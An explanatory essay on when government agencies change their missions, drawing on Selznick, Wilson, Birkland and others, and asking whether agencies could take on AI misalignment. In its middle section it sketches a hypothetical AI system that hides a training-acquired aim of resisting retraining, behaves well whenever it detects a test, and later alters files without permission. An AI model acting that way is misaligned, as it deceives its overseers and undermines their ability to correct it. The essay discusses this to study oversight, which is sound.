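# When government agencies change their missions, and whether they could do so for AI misalignment

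## What it means for an agency to change its mission

A government agency is an organisation that a legislature or head of government sets up to do a particular kind of public work, such as collecting taxes, inspecting factories or approving medicines. When a new problem appears, officials usually treat it as a form of one they already handle, and the agency carries on much as before. Occasionally, though, the agency's purpose changes. Explanations of such changes tend to include five conditions: a disaster that focuses attention, a new statute, a new agency, a determined leader, and the hiring of staff from an outside profession. Whether agencies can change in this way is now a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system may act on aims that nobody meant it to have, and most existing agencies developed around other kinds of danger.

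### Mission and core task

An agency's mission is the purpose it uses to decide what to work on, what to refuse and what counts as success. Its core task is the daily work it trains, organises and rewards its staff to do. Both ideas owe a great deal to the sociologist Philip Selznick's *Leadership in Administration* (1957) and the political scientist James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy*. In a comment that University of California Press prints with Selznick's book, Wilson credited Selznick with inventing "mission" as a concept.

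Selznick separated organisations from institutions. An organisation is a tool, a set of roles and procedures that its owners can redesign or scrap. An institution is an organisation that people have come to value for its own sake. To institutionalise, he wrote, is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". According to AcaWiki's summary of his book *Leadership in administration*, his test is expendability, meaning whether the people inside would throw a structure away once it grew inefficient. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) points out that for Selznick nearly every formal organisation is both things at once, so a decision about procedure can alter what the organisation stands for. Selznick's own example was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to develop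 a poor river basin in the American South. The Authority chose to run its farm programme through local agencies. This won it powerful friends, who protected its electricity programme, but it also tied the Authority to the interests of better-off farmers and led it to oppose conservation policies that it was supposed to promote.

Wilson (1989) argues that an agency's culture forms around its critical tasks. The front-line staff, or "operators", matter most. They define the culture "by what they do" (The Regulatory Review, *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, 2012) and by the habits they pass on. An agency has what Wilson calls a "sense of mission" when its members widely share and warmly endorse a view of its core tasks. This helps managers a lot, because they can state an aim in general terms and trust their subordinates to work out the details.

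Statutes usually give agencies goals that are too vague to determine their daily work. Lee (2016), in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, shows how the same goal leads to different work at different agencies. Protecting consumers means stopping deceptive marketing at one agency, setting rates at another and testing products at a third. Over time the work reshapes the goal. Lee describes the result as a filter that makes some legal duties central to an agency's attention and leaves others at the edge. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, dates from 1934, and both its staff and its critics understand it as a protector of investors. In a 1935 statute on utility companies, Congress told it to look after "investors and consumers", but looking after consumers never became part of the accepted mission. Authority over investment advisers, added in 1940, did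 become part of it, as did language about efficient markets and capital formation, which Congress added in 1996. The SEC's mission absorbed the duties that fitted with protecting investors, and the date or wording of the law made little difference.

### Absorption and mission change

Absorption means handling a new problem with existing categories, tools and measures of success, so that the mission doesn't change. Wilson's book gives an example, according to a review by the policy consultant who writes as davekasten. Inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace regulator, concentrated on clear-cut breaches of safety rules, which were easy to write up, and gave less attention to health hazards that did more damage but were harder to measure. Although health was in the agency's name, the inspectors dealt with it only as far as their safety routines allowed.

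The same review also has examples of an agency refusing a new task and of one absorbing it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not want money for narcotics cases, because agents could not "solve" drug trafficking the way they solve a kidnapping. The Social Security Administration did take on disability benefits. Its staff had been proud of paying pensions on time, but once they had to judge whether applicants were disabled enough to qualify, they missed deadlines and morale collapsed.

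*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) offers a better explanation than laziness or bad faith for why agencies neglect some tasks, drawn from the economics of employment. Suppose Congress gives an agency four tasks, A, B, C and D, and rewards it, through budgets and hearings, for the results Congress can see. If work on A makes the other three easier, the agency will gladly do it. If work on A makes the others harder, the agency risks losing on three tasks to gain on one. If results on A are also hard to measure, even good work on it may earn no credit, while good work on B, C and D reliably does. The agency will therefore do too little of A. This happens even when staff sincerely share Congress's aims, as long as Congress cannot be sure that they do and has to go by what it can measure. A new problem tends to have both disadvantages, since it takes time away from established work and nobody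 has yet agreed how to measure results on it.

Mission change is a lasting change in what an agency works on, whom it promotes and what it counts as failure. Several other events resemble mission change but are easier to see.

Slogans and mission statements are easy to collect, as researchers did for 142 US agencies, but they are also easy to rewrite, so a new one proves only that an agency has changed what it publishes. A bigger budget is also weak evidence of a new mission. According to Wilson, the Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two thirds of its spending, because its staff did not see feeding the poor as their job.

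Reorganisation is harder to dismiss, because it can have large effects. In *Implementing Change*, a chapter on US intelligence agencies, Zegart retells a hypothetical case by the political scientists Bendor and Hammond. Nine analysts each watch one of three kinds of terrorist group in one of three regions, and five of them are worried. They work in three bureaus of three. A bureau chief reports concern if at least two of his analysts are worried, and the director warns the President if at least two chiefs report concern. If the bureaus are organised by region, the five worried analysts are split three, one and one, so only one chief reports concern and the director gives no warning. If the bureaus are organised by type of group, the split is two, two and one, so two chiefs report concern and the director warns the President. The change in structure changed the outcome, though everyone had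 the same job and the same idea of success in both versions. Zegart also cites a suspicion that governments reorganise so often because structural problems look easier to solve than others.

Mission creep is the concept closest to mission change. *Towards Mission Creep* (Rosenbaum, 2020) studies local housing and community development bodies that legislatures created to deal with specific problems. It distinguishes an issue-centred mission, which is guided by the problems named in the founding statute, from an operations-centred one, which is guided by the powers in that statute. A body with broad powers and unreliable funding can slide from the first to the second, looking for other things it is able to do and losing track of its original purpose. This kind of creep can take an agency into a new field without changing its tools or its idea of good work, in which case it is absorption on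 a larger scale.

Drift and a change of mission can overlap, because enough drift can change an agency's mission without anyone choosing it. *Organizational and Institutional Crisis Management* (Kuipers and Wolbers, 2021) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority moved from dams to coal and then to nuclear power, until producing electricity, once a by-product of protecting the valley, had replaced protecting it as the agency's mission.

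### Four tests

The simplest evidence that an agency has changed its mission is a shift in how it uses its staff hours and money. An agency that announces a new priority but assigns six people to it has not changed its mission. However, work can grow without becoming central. The SEC vigorously enforced the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a law against bribing foreign officials, for a decade and a half, yet Lee finds that few people regard policing corruption as part of its core mission. Many criticised the agency for the effort. Staffing and spending records can also mislead, because a manager can record old work under a new heading.

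Promotions show what an agency rewards. If staff who specialise in the new work reach senior posts, ambitious recruits will follow them. Zegart argues that reforms last only when going along with them benefits the career of each person involved. But careers take years to unfold, so promotions are a late sign of change. A senior title can also mislead. In the years after September 11, 2001, the FBI's top counterterrorism post was senior, but eight people held it for an average of about a year each.

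A third kind of evidence is what the agency now counts as failure, as shown by which events set off an internal inquiry, which numbers managers dread, and what officials apologise for. An agency whose mission has changed will treat as its own failure something it once considered someone else's concern. The difficulty, as Biber describes, is that some failures are hard to measure and some leave no trace, so an agency may care about them without any visible sign that it does. It may also adopt a convenient number as a stand-in for the new goal and then pursue the number instead.

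The best test of whether an agency has changed its mission is whether it ever decides a case against its old purpose. Many agencies have two purposes in tension. US law requires the Federal Aviation Administration to encourage civil aviation and keep it safe, and the Food and Drug Administration to review new drugs promptly and keep dangerous ones off the market. When officials give up something they were trained to pursue for the sake of the newer aim, the decision is hard to fake. Such cases may be rare, though, and may not come up at all where the old and new work support each other. The refusal may also come from another agency. The Fish and Wildlife Service can obstruct other agencies' projects under the Endangered Species Act, and a project dropped for that reason is evidence of the Service's mission rather than the proposing agency's.

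A single such decision might be a fluke or done for publicity. Several over some years, along with promotions that reflect the same priorities, would be strong evidence that the agency's mission had changed. Staff hours and spending alone would not be strong evidence.

### An AI system that hides its aims

Discussions of AI risk distinguish misuse from misalignment. Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster has it write convincing letters to pensioners. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It can arise because developers train these systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system may learn something other than what its trainers meant to teach. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct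 or stop an AI system. But people keep control if the developer notices the problem and can still retrain the system or switch it off.

Suppose a developer brings a new system for review before release to an agency whose experience is all with misuse. The examiners ask the system for help with a poison, a bank break-in and a forged identity, and it refuses every time. They also check how the developer vets its customers and find nothing wrong. But the system picked up an aim in training that neither the examiners nor the developer know about, such as preventing later training from changing its behaviour, and it behaves as the developer wishes whenever there are signs of a test. This case is invented and simpler than the AI incidents of 2026, but it is useful because no person in it intends harm.

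An agency that fits the case into its existing mission checks who might misuse the system, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and whether the developer's paperwork is accurate. The system passes. If it changes files without permission some months later, the agency opens an inquiry under an existing category, such as computer intrusion, product defect or false statement by a company. Investigators look for an outsider who gave the order, find none, and have the developer close the gap in file permissions. The agency then records an intrusion from an unknown source and a repaired vulnerability, which is accurate but leaves out what the system was trying to do.

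An agency with a changed mission would ask different questions from the start. It would ask whether the system behaves the same way when nothing suggests a test, and what evidence there is about its aims apart from its own answers. It would also ask whether the developer could find out if those aims were wrong, and could still correct or stop the system. On the available evidence, the agency might well pass the system on misuse and leave the question of its aims open. After the incident with the files, it would want to know why the system made the changes before it let anyone close the case.

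The four tests would tell the two agencies apart roughly as follows.

| Test | The agency absorbs the case | The agency has changed its mission |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours and money | More examiners run more misuse checks | A permanent staff looks for concealed aims |
| Promotion | The best intrusion investigators rise | Specialists in how systems behave unobserved reach posts with power over a release |
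| What counts as failure | A malicious user gets dangerous help | A system with hidden aims gets approval, even if no harm follows |
| A decision against the old purpose | Approval, because every misuse check came back clean | Approval withheld, although the system would be useful for catching misusers |

In the third row, the system successfully goes on hiding its aims, so neither agency has a failure to record, including the one that never looked. For misalignment, then, the absence of recorded failures is very weak evidence that an agency is coping. What its staff look for and what they would be willing to hold back are better signs.

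### Why absorption is often sensible

Absorption can still be a good choice, because existing staff can start immediately. A new unit first needs money, recruits and procedures, and a new agency also needs a statute. If an AI system has broken into a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to remove it and fix the vulnerability it used. People who know how to respond to intrusions can do both without a theory of why the AI system broke in.

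Agencies are also limited to the powers a legislature gave them, and courts can strike down actions that exceed those powers. When an official treats a misaligned AI system as a defective product, that may be the only description that gives him legal authority to act.

An agency's existing skills also matter. Lee thinks people rely far too much on the idea of a core mission, but he accepts that, other things being equal, an agency is more likely to succeed at work that fits its core mission, because it can mobilise its staff, draw on existing expertise and balance its aims with less internal friction. He objects that if every agency focuses on its own core mission, some duties are core to none of them, and these gaps tend to come to light through a crisis or a scandal.

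One option for an agency with two purposes is to give each purpose its own agency, and US policymakers moved in that direction after the Gulf oil spill and the collapse of the housing market. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) tests the idea with a formal model. In the model, an agency performs worse when it is uncertain which goal comes first. Separation can be even worse, because the tasks behind the two goals may need coordination, and that need grows under the same conditions that make the uncertainty most harmful. Misuse and misalignment seem to need this kind of coordination, since both kinds of examiner need access to the same systems, often before release, and a finding by one may change what the other should look for.

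There is also a case for creating new agencies. davekasten used to believe that a new threat calls for speed and therefore for existing capabilities. Reading Wilson made him less sure, because an agency that does not want a job may fight it even with unlimited funding. He thinks preparing for possible threats from superintelligent computer programs is one of the jobs that fit existing agency cultures badly. He leans towards new agencies that want the work, but admits he does not know how to get Congress to create them.

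The two positions are closer than they look. Absorption works when the old categories lead to roughly the right action, as with the hospital, and fails when they produce a clean result for an irrelevant question, as in the review of the concealing system. In the second case, officials who work quickly and skillfully only reach the wrong answer sooner. Similarly, Kuipers and Wolbers report from studies of how people make sense of a crisis that a firm commitment to one view of the situation helps them coordinate and act, but can also blind them to changes. The officials involved cannot always tell which is happening.

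### Why the evidence is hard to read

Most knowledge of mission change comes from case histories, which writers choose because something changed. Zegart points out the same problem in business books. The best known, Peters and Waterman's study of excellent companies, found traits that top performers shared and concluded that those traits explained their success, but mediocre companies may have had them too. A history of an agency that changed after a disaster may likewise credit the wrong causes unless someone also counts the disasters after which nothing changed, and few books cover those. Failure seems to be the usual result even among firms, which have more freedom to reform themselves. Zegart cites a 2008 McKinsey survey in which only about a third of 3,199 executives described a transformation that succeeded.

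The five conditions also tend to occur together. A disaster leads to a statute, the statute creates an agency, the agency gets a forceful first director, and the director hires engineers or scientists. If the mission then changes, any or all of the five may have caused it. Five conditions that can each be present or absent have 32 possible combinations, and a historian may have only a dozen well-documented cases, most of them concentrated in a few of those combinations. Statistical methods cannot separate the effects of the conditions with so few and such similar cases. It is more useful to follow a single case closely, noting what changed between the disaster and the statute, or between the statute and the new director's arrival, and to look for cases in which one condition was missing.

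Relying on documents also makes it harder to tell how much an agency has changed. Selznick found that formal structure and everyday conduct were only loosely connected at the Tennessee Valley Authority. Archives preserve statutes, charts and speeches but mostly not the habits of front-line staff, so researchers who rely on archives will tend to see more change than there was. They will also miss small changes in practice that no one wrote down.

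Whether an agency is judged a success can depend on when the judgment is made. Wilson praised the FBI and the Army Corps of Engineers at length in 1989, but as davekasten notes, their reputations looked very different within ten years. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had a reputation as a success for decades. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission forced it to shut five reactors on safety grounds. Two TVA chairmen had to step down, and almost half the TVA's staff lost their jobs.

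## Focusing events: when a disaster changes an agency and when it does not

Of the five conditions, the disaster usually comes first. Much of the research on whether disasters cause change goes back to the political scientist Thomas Birkland. He set out his theory in *After Disaster* (1997), a comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He took the term "focusing event" from another political scientist, John Kingdon, and narrowed its meaning.

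### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon (1984) used the term "focusing event" for a disaster, a symbol that suddenly caught on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland limited the term to disasters. Under his definition, quoted in full in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to decide quietly how to present it.

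Birkland calls this a *potential* focusing event because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will get. In his own work he looked for effects over the following two years. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If an event counted as focusing only after it drew attention, calling it focusing could not explain the attention. A researcher can check the four parts of Birkland's definition without knowing what happened next.

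A slow harm doesn't meet Birkland's definition because it isn't sudden. Officials can follow it for years through what Kingdon called indicators, which are statistics such as the unemployment rate. A scandal may break suddenly, but it usually exposes misconduct that somebody inside already knew about, and it need not involve a disaster. A near miss can qualify, since the definition includes events that only suggest harm, but the public has to hear of it at once, and often only the operator knows. If an AI developer finds a hidden aim in a system during testing and retrains it, that is a near miss, but it won't draw public attention unless the news gets out.

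### From the event to changed practice

A disaster changes an agency through several steps. People pay attention to the event, they blame someone or something for it, one explanation becomes accepted, and officials change the law or their daily practice to fit that explanation. The process can stop at any step.

Attention depends partly on how concentrated the harm is. Aviation has more focusing events than road travel, although flying is safer, because one crash can kill many people in one place. Attention also depends on the setting. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues that the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill off Alaska in 1989 shocked Americans more than a spill in an industrial area would have, because it oiled wildlife in a supposedly pristine wilderness. A single event may still not lead to reform. In research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, one-off disasters tended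 not to open the way to reform, while repeated experience of the same problem did.

The next step is assigning blame, which the people responsible have good reason to resist. They can say the event was bad luck that no one could have foreseen, or they can dispute that anything failed. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant and partly melted down, but by all accounts the accident killed no one, and it did no visible damage. The industry's representatives readily testified about it before Congress, arguing that the plant's backup systems had worked. Oil companies could not make a similar argument after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which had visibly killed seabirds. They testified less often than before the spill, and when they did testify, they talked about oil spills in general. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998)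 compares natural disasters and industrial accidents and finds that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue after an event.

People may agree that something went wrong but disagree about what it was. Birkland and Regina Lawrence studied the debate over school shootings in the United States, including the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School. News reports and speeches in Congress blamed easy access to guns, violent entertainment, lax parents and underfunded prevention programmes, among other things. Congress responded with harsher criminal penalties and money for school security. It could not easily restrict what films and games contain, and local governments run the schools. So a law may reflect one explanation over others simply because the legislature has the power to act on it.

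Kingdon's idea of a policy window helps explain which proposals get through. He describes three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, worked-out proposals, and politics, including the public mood and who holds office. A window is a short period in which advocates, whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, can attach a proposal to a problem while politicians are receptive. A disaster can open the window by drawing attention to a problem, but advocates have to supply the proposal. They therefore tend to blame the disaster on the failure to adopt what they already wanted. Their opponents mostly need to delay a decision until the alarm fades and the proposal's drawbacks become clearer.

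Two American statutes show how much the response to a disaster depends on which proposals already exist. The *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed the USA Patriot Act, which made terrorism-related crimes easier to prosecute. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years.

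### Four kinds of disaster compared

*Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland's second book, compares homeland security, aviation security, earthquakes and hurricanes, and distinguishes policy change from learning. Policy changes when a legislature passes a law or an agency issues a rule. Learning requires officials to use new information about why the disaster happened. The Patriot Act clearly changed policy, but it is doubtful whether anyone had learned much by the time it passed. Researchers further divide learning into instrumental learning, which is about whether the existing tools work, and social learning, which is about what the problem is. An agency can do a good deal of instrumental learning without changing its mission. Social learning is much closer to mission change because it can alter what the agency counts as failure.

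In homeland security, change came before learning. Congress passed the Patriot Act and voted to create the Department of Homeland Security before the national commission on the attacks had made much progress. The commission reported in 2004, so neither decision could have drawn on its conclusions.

In aviation security, by contrast, most of the learning seems to have happened before the disaster. The September 11 hijackers carried weapons through weak checkpoints and forced their way through cockpit doors that did not lock. Specialists had known about such weaknesses for years, and the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, had already made them think of aviation as a target. Legislation after September 11 dealt with screening and cockpit doors, but also with bomb detection and checks on airport employees, which had little to do with how these hijackings worked. Birkland concludes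 that the attacks produced few new ideas about aviation security. Instead, they gave specialists an opportunity to collect old ideas and get them adopted.

The main lesson experts drew from earthquakes and hurricanes was to reduce damage beforehand, through building codes, land-use rules and sensibly priced insurance. This is called mitigation. Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977, partly in response to earthquakes in Alaska and California. Outside California, though, states did little planning, and the people who wrote building codes usually did not consider earthquakes. Congress did not create a similar programme for windstorms until 2004, when it used the earthquake programme as a model. Federal flood insurance required some precautions in new buildings, but its artificially low premiums encouraged people to build in places that flood.

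A 1988 statute went further and gave states money for mitigation, but only after a disaster, when residents and local officials mostly want to rebuild. Between 1988 and mid-1996, spending under that provision was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. Birkland judged that the idea of mitigation had entered the law without changing how officials behaved, because they gain more politically from handing out relief quickly than from spending the same money on prevention.

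Birkland lists several things that help turn attention into policy: media coverage, concern among a large part of the public, advocacy groups, and existing ideas. The hazards experts had plenty of ideas and some sympathetic coverage after each disaster, but they had no popular movement behind them, and interest in mitigation stayed mostly within their profession. The comparison covers only four domains in one country, and two of those involve the same attack, so it can't show how much each condition matters. It does show that passing a law is a poor test of whether anyone learned from a disaster.

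### How agencies divide their attention

Because an agency's attention is limited, a disaster in one field can also lead it to neglect another. After 2001, terrorism took attention away from natural hazards. Birkland argues that this undid some earlier progress on mitigation and contributed to the poor federal response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

Agencies can organise that attention in two basic ways. If leaders delegate problems to specialised units, the agency can work on many at once, though each unit will see its problem in terms of its usual work. If leaders centralise attention, they can set one priority for everyone but can deal with only a few matters at a time. *Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) develops a theory of the effects of these arrangements and illustrates it with terrorism. It traces how much attention US federal agencies gave the threat as it rose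 on the national agenda in the 1980s and 1990s, and then after the 2001 attacks, when the new Department of Homeland Security centralised that attention.

They call their finding a paradox. Concentrating authority at the top is supposed to give leaders control over the content and speed of policy, but leaders have the same limited attention as everyone else, so they control much less than the organisation chart suggests. Delegation does not solve the problem either, because a specialised unit may treat the new threat as part of its existing work. The study covers one department after one exceptional attack, so it makes the argument plausible but does not show how common the pattern is.

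Size and legal form also matter. *Organisation, information processing, and policy change in US federal bureaucracies* (Workman, Robinson and Bark, 2024) uses 63,289 items from the federal regulatory agenda between 2008 and 2016 to test punctuated equilibrium, the idea that policy stays almost still for long periods and then jumps, because organisations overlook a problem until they no longer can. Statistically, this pattern appears as "fat tails", meaning more very large changes than a bell curve would predict. Smaller kinds of organisation had fatter tails, while larger ones changed more smoothly. Workman and colleagues suggest that large bureaucracies may cope better when the definition of a problem changes, contrary to the usual view that small organisations are nimble.

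After a focusing event, this could mean that a large department adjusts gradually while a small commission does nothing at first and then changes abruptly. But smooth change in a list of planned rules is also compatible with absorption, since the list doesn't show whom agencies promoted or what they would refuse.

### When the harm arrives slowly

COVID-19 is a hard case for Birkland's theory because it killed millions of people and dominated politics but did not begin with a single moment of shock. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland himself, found that it only partly fitted the definition of a focusing event. It was rare and very harmful, but it was global, whereas focusing events usually strike one place. Officials also knew about it before the public did. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, the *New York Times* first covered it on January 6,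 and most Americans probably paid little attention until February or March. DeLeo and colleagues also say that the pandemic was not sudden, at least for policymakers in Washington. That is more debatable, since they treat hurricanes as sudden even though forecasters give several days' warning.

They then measured attention over 103 quarters, from 1995 to August 2020, by counting mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times*. For each disease they estimated how attention rose with the number of cases. By their reading of the model, an increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, went with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Record* and more than 300 percent more newspaper stories. These percentages are probably too low, because in the usual version of such a model the coefficient they report for Congress, 0.706, means a doubling.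 The estimate also rests on only nine months of the pandemic.

Among the older diseases in the same data, about 685 additional cases of SARS were associated with 16 percent more entries in the *Congressional Record*, while about eight additional cases of avian influenza were associated with 32 percent more. Members of Congress were evidently reacting to how serious avian influenza might become.

By the third quarter of 2020, Congress had enacted eleven laws in response to COVID-19, including a relief package of about $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for relief, testing and care or loosened the rules of existing programmes. When small businesses complained about the terms of a loan scheme, Congress changed them, which is an example of instrumental learning. None of the laws tried to reform institutions to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues expected such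 reforms later, but their evidence ends during the emergency, so it tells us more about lawmaking during a disaster than about a disaster's lasting effects.

They propose sorting events by how fast signs of harm build up and how long the event lasts.

| | Lasts weeks or a couple of months | Lasts many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Harm builds up gradually | Small Ebola outbreaks: little attention in Washington | Avian influenza: time to prepare in advance |
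| Harm builds up rapidly | Most natural disasters, SARS in 2003: a burst of attention and modest adjustments | COVID-19: several policy windows, used mostly for relief |

So a slow harm can get attention if the bad news comes quickly enough, and a long crisis gives reformers more than one chance. But it is harder to assign blame for a slow harm. *The Political Impact of Environmental Disasters*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, compares a contaminated river with climate change. People can see the river and look for whoever polluted it, while climate change has no obvious culprit and requires planning beyond the next election.

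### Whether a large enough disaster suffices

A very severe disaster is hard to ignore, and DeLeo and colleagues accept that severity can bring about policy change, sometimes from sheer necessity. But if agencies generally fail to change because the disasters so far have not been bad enough, as many people assume, then countries that suffered worse disasters should have reformed more.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested this in 85 countries. Under a United Nations agreement, governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. The researchers checked whether average scores rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries where the disasters of 2007–2011 had been unusually frequent, deadly or costly, or had affected unusually many people. They judged what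 was unusual by each country's own standards, since the same earthquake can be routine in one country and exceptional in another.

They found no such effect. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, for different kinds of hazard and in both rich and poor countries. Japan's losses, which included the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima nuclear disaster, were 3.4 times its thirty-year average, but its score did not change. Chile's losses were about five and a half times its average, and its score rose by 0.85, the second largest increase in the study. About three quarters of the countries reported some improvement, so policy was changing in many places for reasons other than the scale of recent disasters.

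Governments score themselves, and officials may well overrate their own work or interpret the scale differently. The study also measures national policy on disaster risk, so it could miss an agency that changed completely after one event. It undermines the idea that more damage reliably brings more reform, though it does not show that disasters never matter. A 2025 review by Kirk, Ricart and colleagues, *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?*, also casts doubt on this idea. It covered 99 papers, mostly about wealthy countries, on hazards that hit farming, forestry and fishing. The review found limited evidence of political or legal change, and the changes it did find tended to be small, such as a review of existing policy or a transfer of responsibility between levels of government.

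One reason may be that a big crisis leaves less room for reform than it seems to, as Arjen Boin and Paul 't Hart argued in *Public Leadership in Times of Crisis* (2003). The public expects leaders in a crisis to limit the damage, restore order and reassure people that their institutions work. A reformer has to persuade the same people that those institutions are failing and need to change. Doing both at once is difficult, and a leader who tries to use the crisis for reform may look opportunistic or make the disruption worse. On this view, a larger disaster increases both the demand for change and the pressure to return to normal. The argument is about political leadership in general, and it leaves room for reform after the emergency if people are still interested.

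The other reason is that a disaster's effect depends more on how people interpret it than on its size. After September 11, people interpreted the same event differently. Most political leaders and popular media explained it as an attack on America by terrorists, and the response centred on criminal law, intelligence and a new department. Aviation specialists also saw a failure of airport and aircraft security, and won changes in their own field. Fukushima likewise revived debates about nuclear power in several countries, which reached different conclusions.

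Birkland's change of mind also supports this view. His early models related attention to deaths, property damage and the number of people at risk, and gave little weight to what people said about the event. By 2019 he was calling that approach "at best incomplete". He now thinks that more information about a disaster can leave its meaning as disputed as before, and that large disasters become symbols that each side can use for its own purposes.

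However, an explanation may win because its supporters were already powerful or had a bill ready, and it would then be a mistake to credit the explanation itself for the change. People also credit disasters with changes that began earlier. Many believe that Three Mile Island ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States, but the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones found that the old alliance promoting it had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident. Nobody has tested the effect of explanations across 85 countries, as Nohrstedt and colleagues did for damage. *Revisiting the role of disasters in climate policy-making* (2024) notes that recent research has made little progress in explaining why the results of disasters differ so much. The evidence that a disaster's size alone does not determine whether an agency changes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any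 particular alternative.

Still, the accepted explanation for a disaster largely determines what an agency has to do to satisfy its critics. If people conclude that it lacked money or staff, it can ask for more and go on as before. Its mission comes under pressure only if they conclude that it was looking for the wrong things. People could disagree in this way about the AI incidents of 2026, because a break-in by an AI system can look like an ordinary failure of computer security.

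## Legislative mandates

When people decide that an agency was looking for the wrong things, legislators often pass a law specifying what it should look for. Such a law creates a mandate, which is a duty or power given to an agency by statute. Some mandates let an agency carry on almost as before, while others change what its staff must do before they can finish a piece of work.

### Four kinds of mandate

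The mildest kind of legislative mandate adds a new purpose to an agency's existing ones. Around 1900, as Biber recounts, Congress told the US Forest Service to manage the national forests for timber and to protect water supplies. In 1960, Congress added outdoor recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish. Under such a law, a forester can legitimately spend a week working on trout streams. But the law doesn't settle how much timber to give up for a trout stream, so the agency decides that with its existing staff and habits.

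A substantive standard is a test that a decision must pass. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied one since 1962. According to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, a company that wants to sell a new drug must show "substantial evidence" that the drug works for its stated use. Such a standard affects the agency's core work because reviewers must apply it to every application. It is weaker when its terms are vague and the agency judges its own compliance. For example, Congress required the Forest Service in 1976 to provide for a diversity of plants and animals, yet logging in the national forests reached historic highs in the 1980s.

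An action-forcing requirement obliges an agency to take a procedural step before acting, such as publishing a study or consulting independent experts. The National Environmental Policy Act is the best-known American example. The agency can then decide as it likes, but the step can still affect the decision if it comes early enough and people outside the agency can use the results. Otherwise a small office or a contractor can complete the step while everyone else works as usual.

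The last kind is a deadline with a penalty for missing it. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to FDA's history of the 1962 amendments. If reviewers were slow, the agency lost its chance to block the application. The 1962 amendments gave the agency 180 days and required its approval before any new drug could be sold, so delay hurt the manufacturer instead.

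Deadlines affect an agency's core task, since they change how staff spend each day, but they reward speed. In 1992 the FDA began charging companies fees to pay for timely reviews. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later led a paper claiming that the rush to approve drugs on time caused more safety problems after they reached the market. A former FDA employee, writing in Asterisk, recalls that the agency disagreed.

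### Why agencies neglect added purposes

Biber argues that agencies do too little about goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easy to measure. He gives several reasons why an agency can seldom fix this by finding a way to measure the neglected goal, even though doing so should let it show Congress good results on all its goals.

Some goals are expensive or nearly impossible to measure. In the 1980s, a researcher estimated that tracking yearly population changes in one major bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Measuring other goals requires judgment. Estimates of how much federal land in Utah was wild enough to count as wilderness ranged from 3.4 million acres to over 9 million, depending on whether the government or environmentalists did the survey.

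The agency may also have good reasons for concentrating on one goal. It usually pays less than private employers, so it attracts people partly by offering work they believe in. A narrow goal makes it easier to judge employees' performance and for them to show future employers what they achieved. After an agency has hired foresters this way for a generation, its staff will see a new duty from a forester's point of view.

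The Forest Service is Biber's main example. After the laws of 1960 and 1976, it kept raising timber production through the 1980s, often causing serious environmental damage. In the 1970s, biologists in the Pacific Northwest began to worry that logging old forests was harming the spotted owl, but the Service was slow to collect information about the bird. In a 1990 survey, its employees described it as heavily focused on timber.

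In the 1980s, however, the congressional committees that controlled the Service's budget wanted more timber, and so did President Reagan. The Service may therefore have been following the instructions attached to its funding. Biber acknowledges this pressure but treats Congress as a single body whose wishes appear in its statutes, which he admits is a simplification. Under that simplification, the Service appears to have neglected Congress's wishes even if it was obeying the committees.

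*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) compares many US federal agencies and finds that those with more programmes perform worse. The main reason seems to be that some programmes require an agency to support and restrain the same people. Staff in such agencies are less sure how their work relates to the agency's goals. If conflict between programmes is the main reason, a legislature should worry less about how many purposes an agency has than about whether a new one would require it to restrain the people it has been helping.

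### The Army Corps of Engineers after 2007

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds and maintains levees, harbours and other water projects. It studies each proposed project first, and Congress relies on the study when deciding whether to authorise construction. By the early 2000s these studies had a poor reputation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined four of them and found that they understated costs, overstated benefits and used outdated data. In 2005, levees the Corps had built in New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina.

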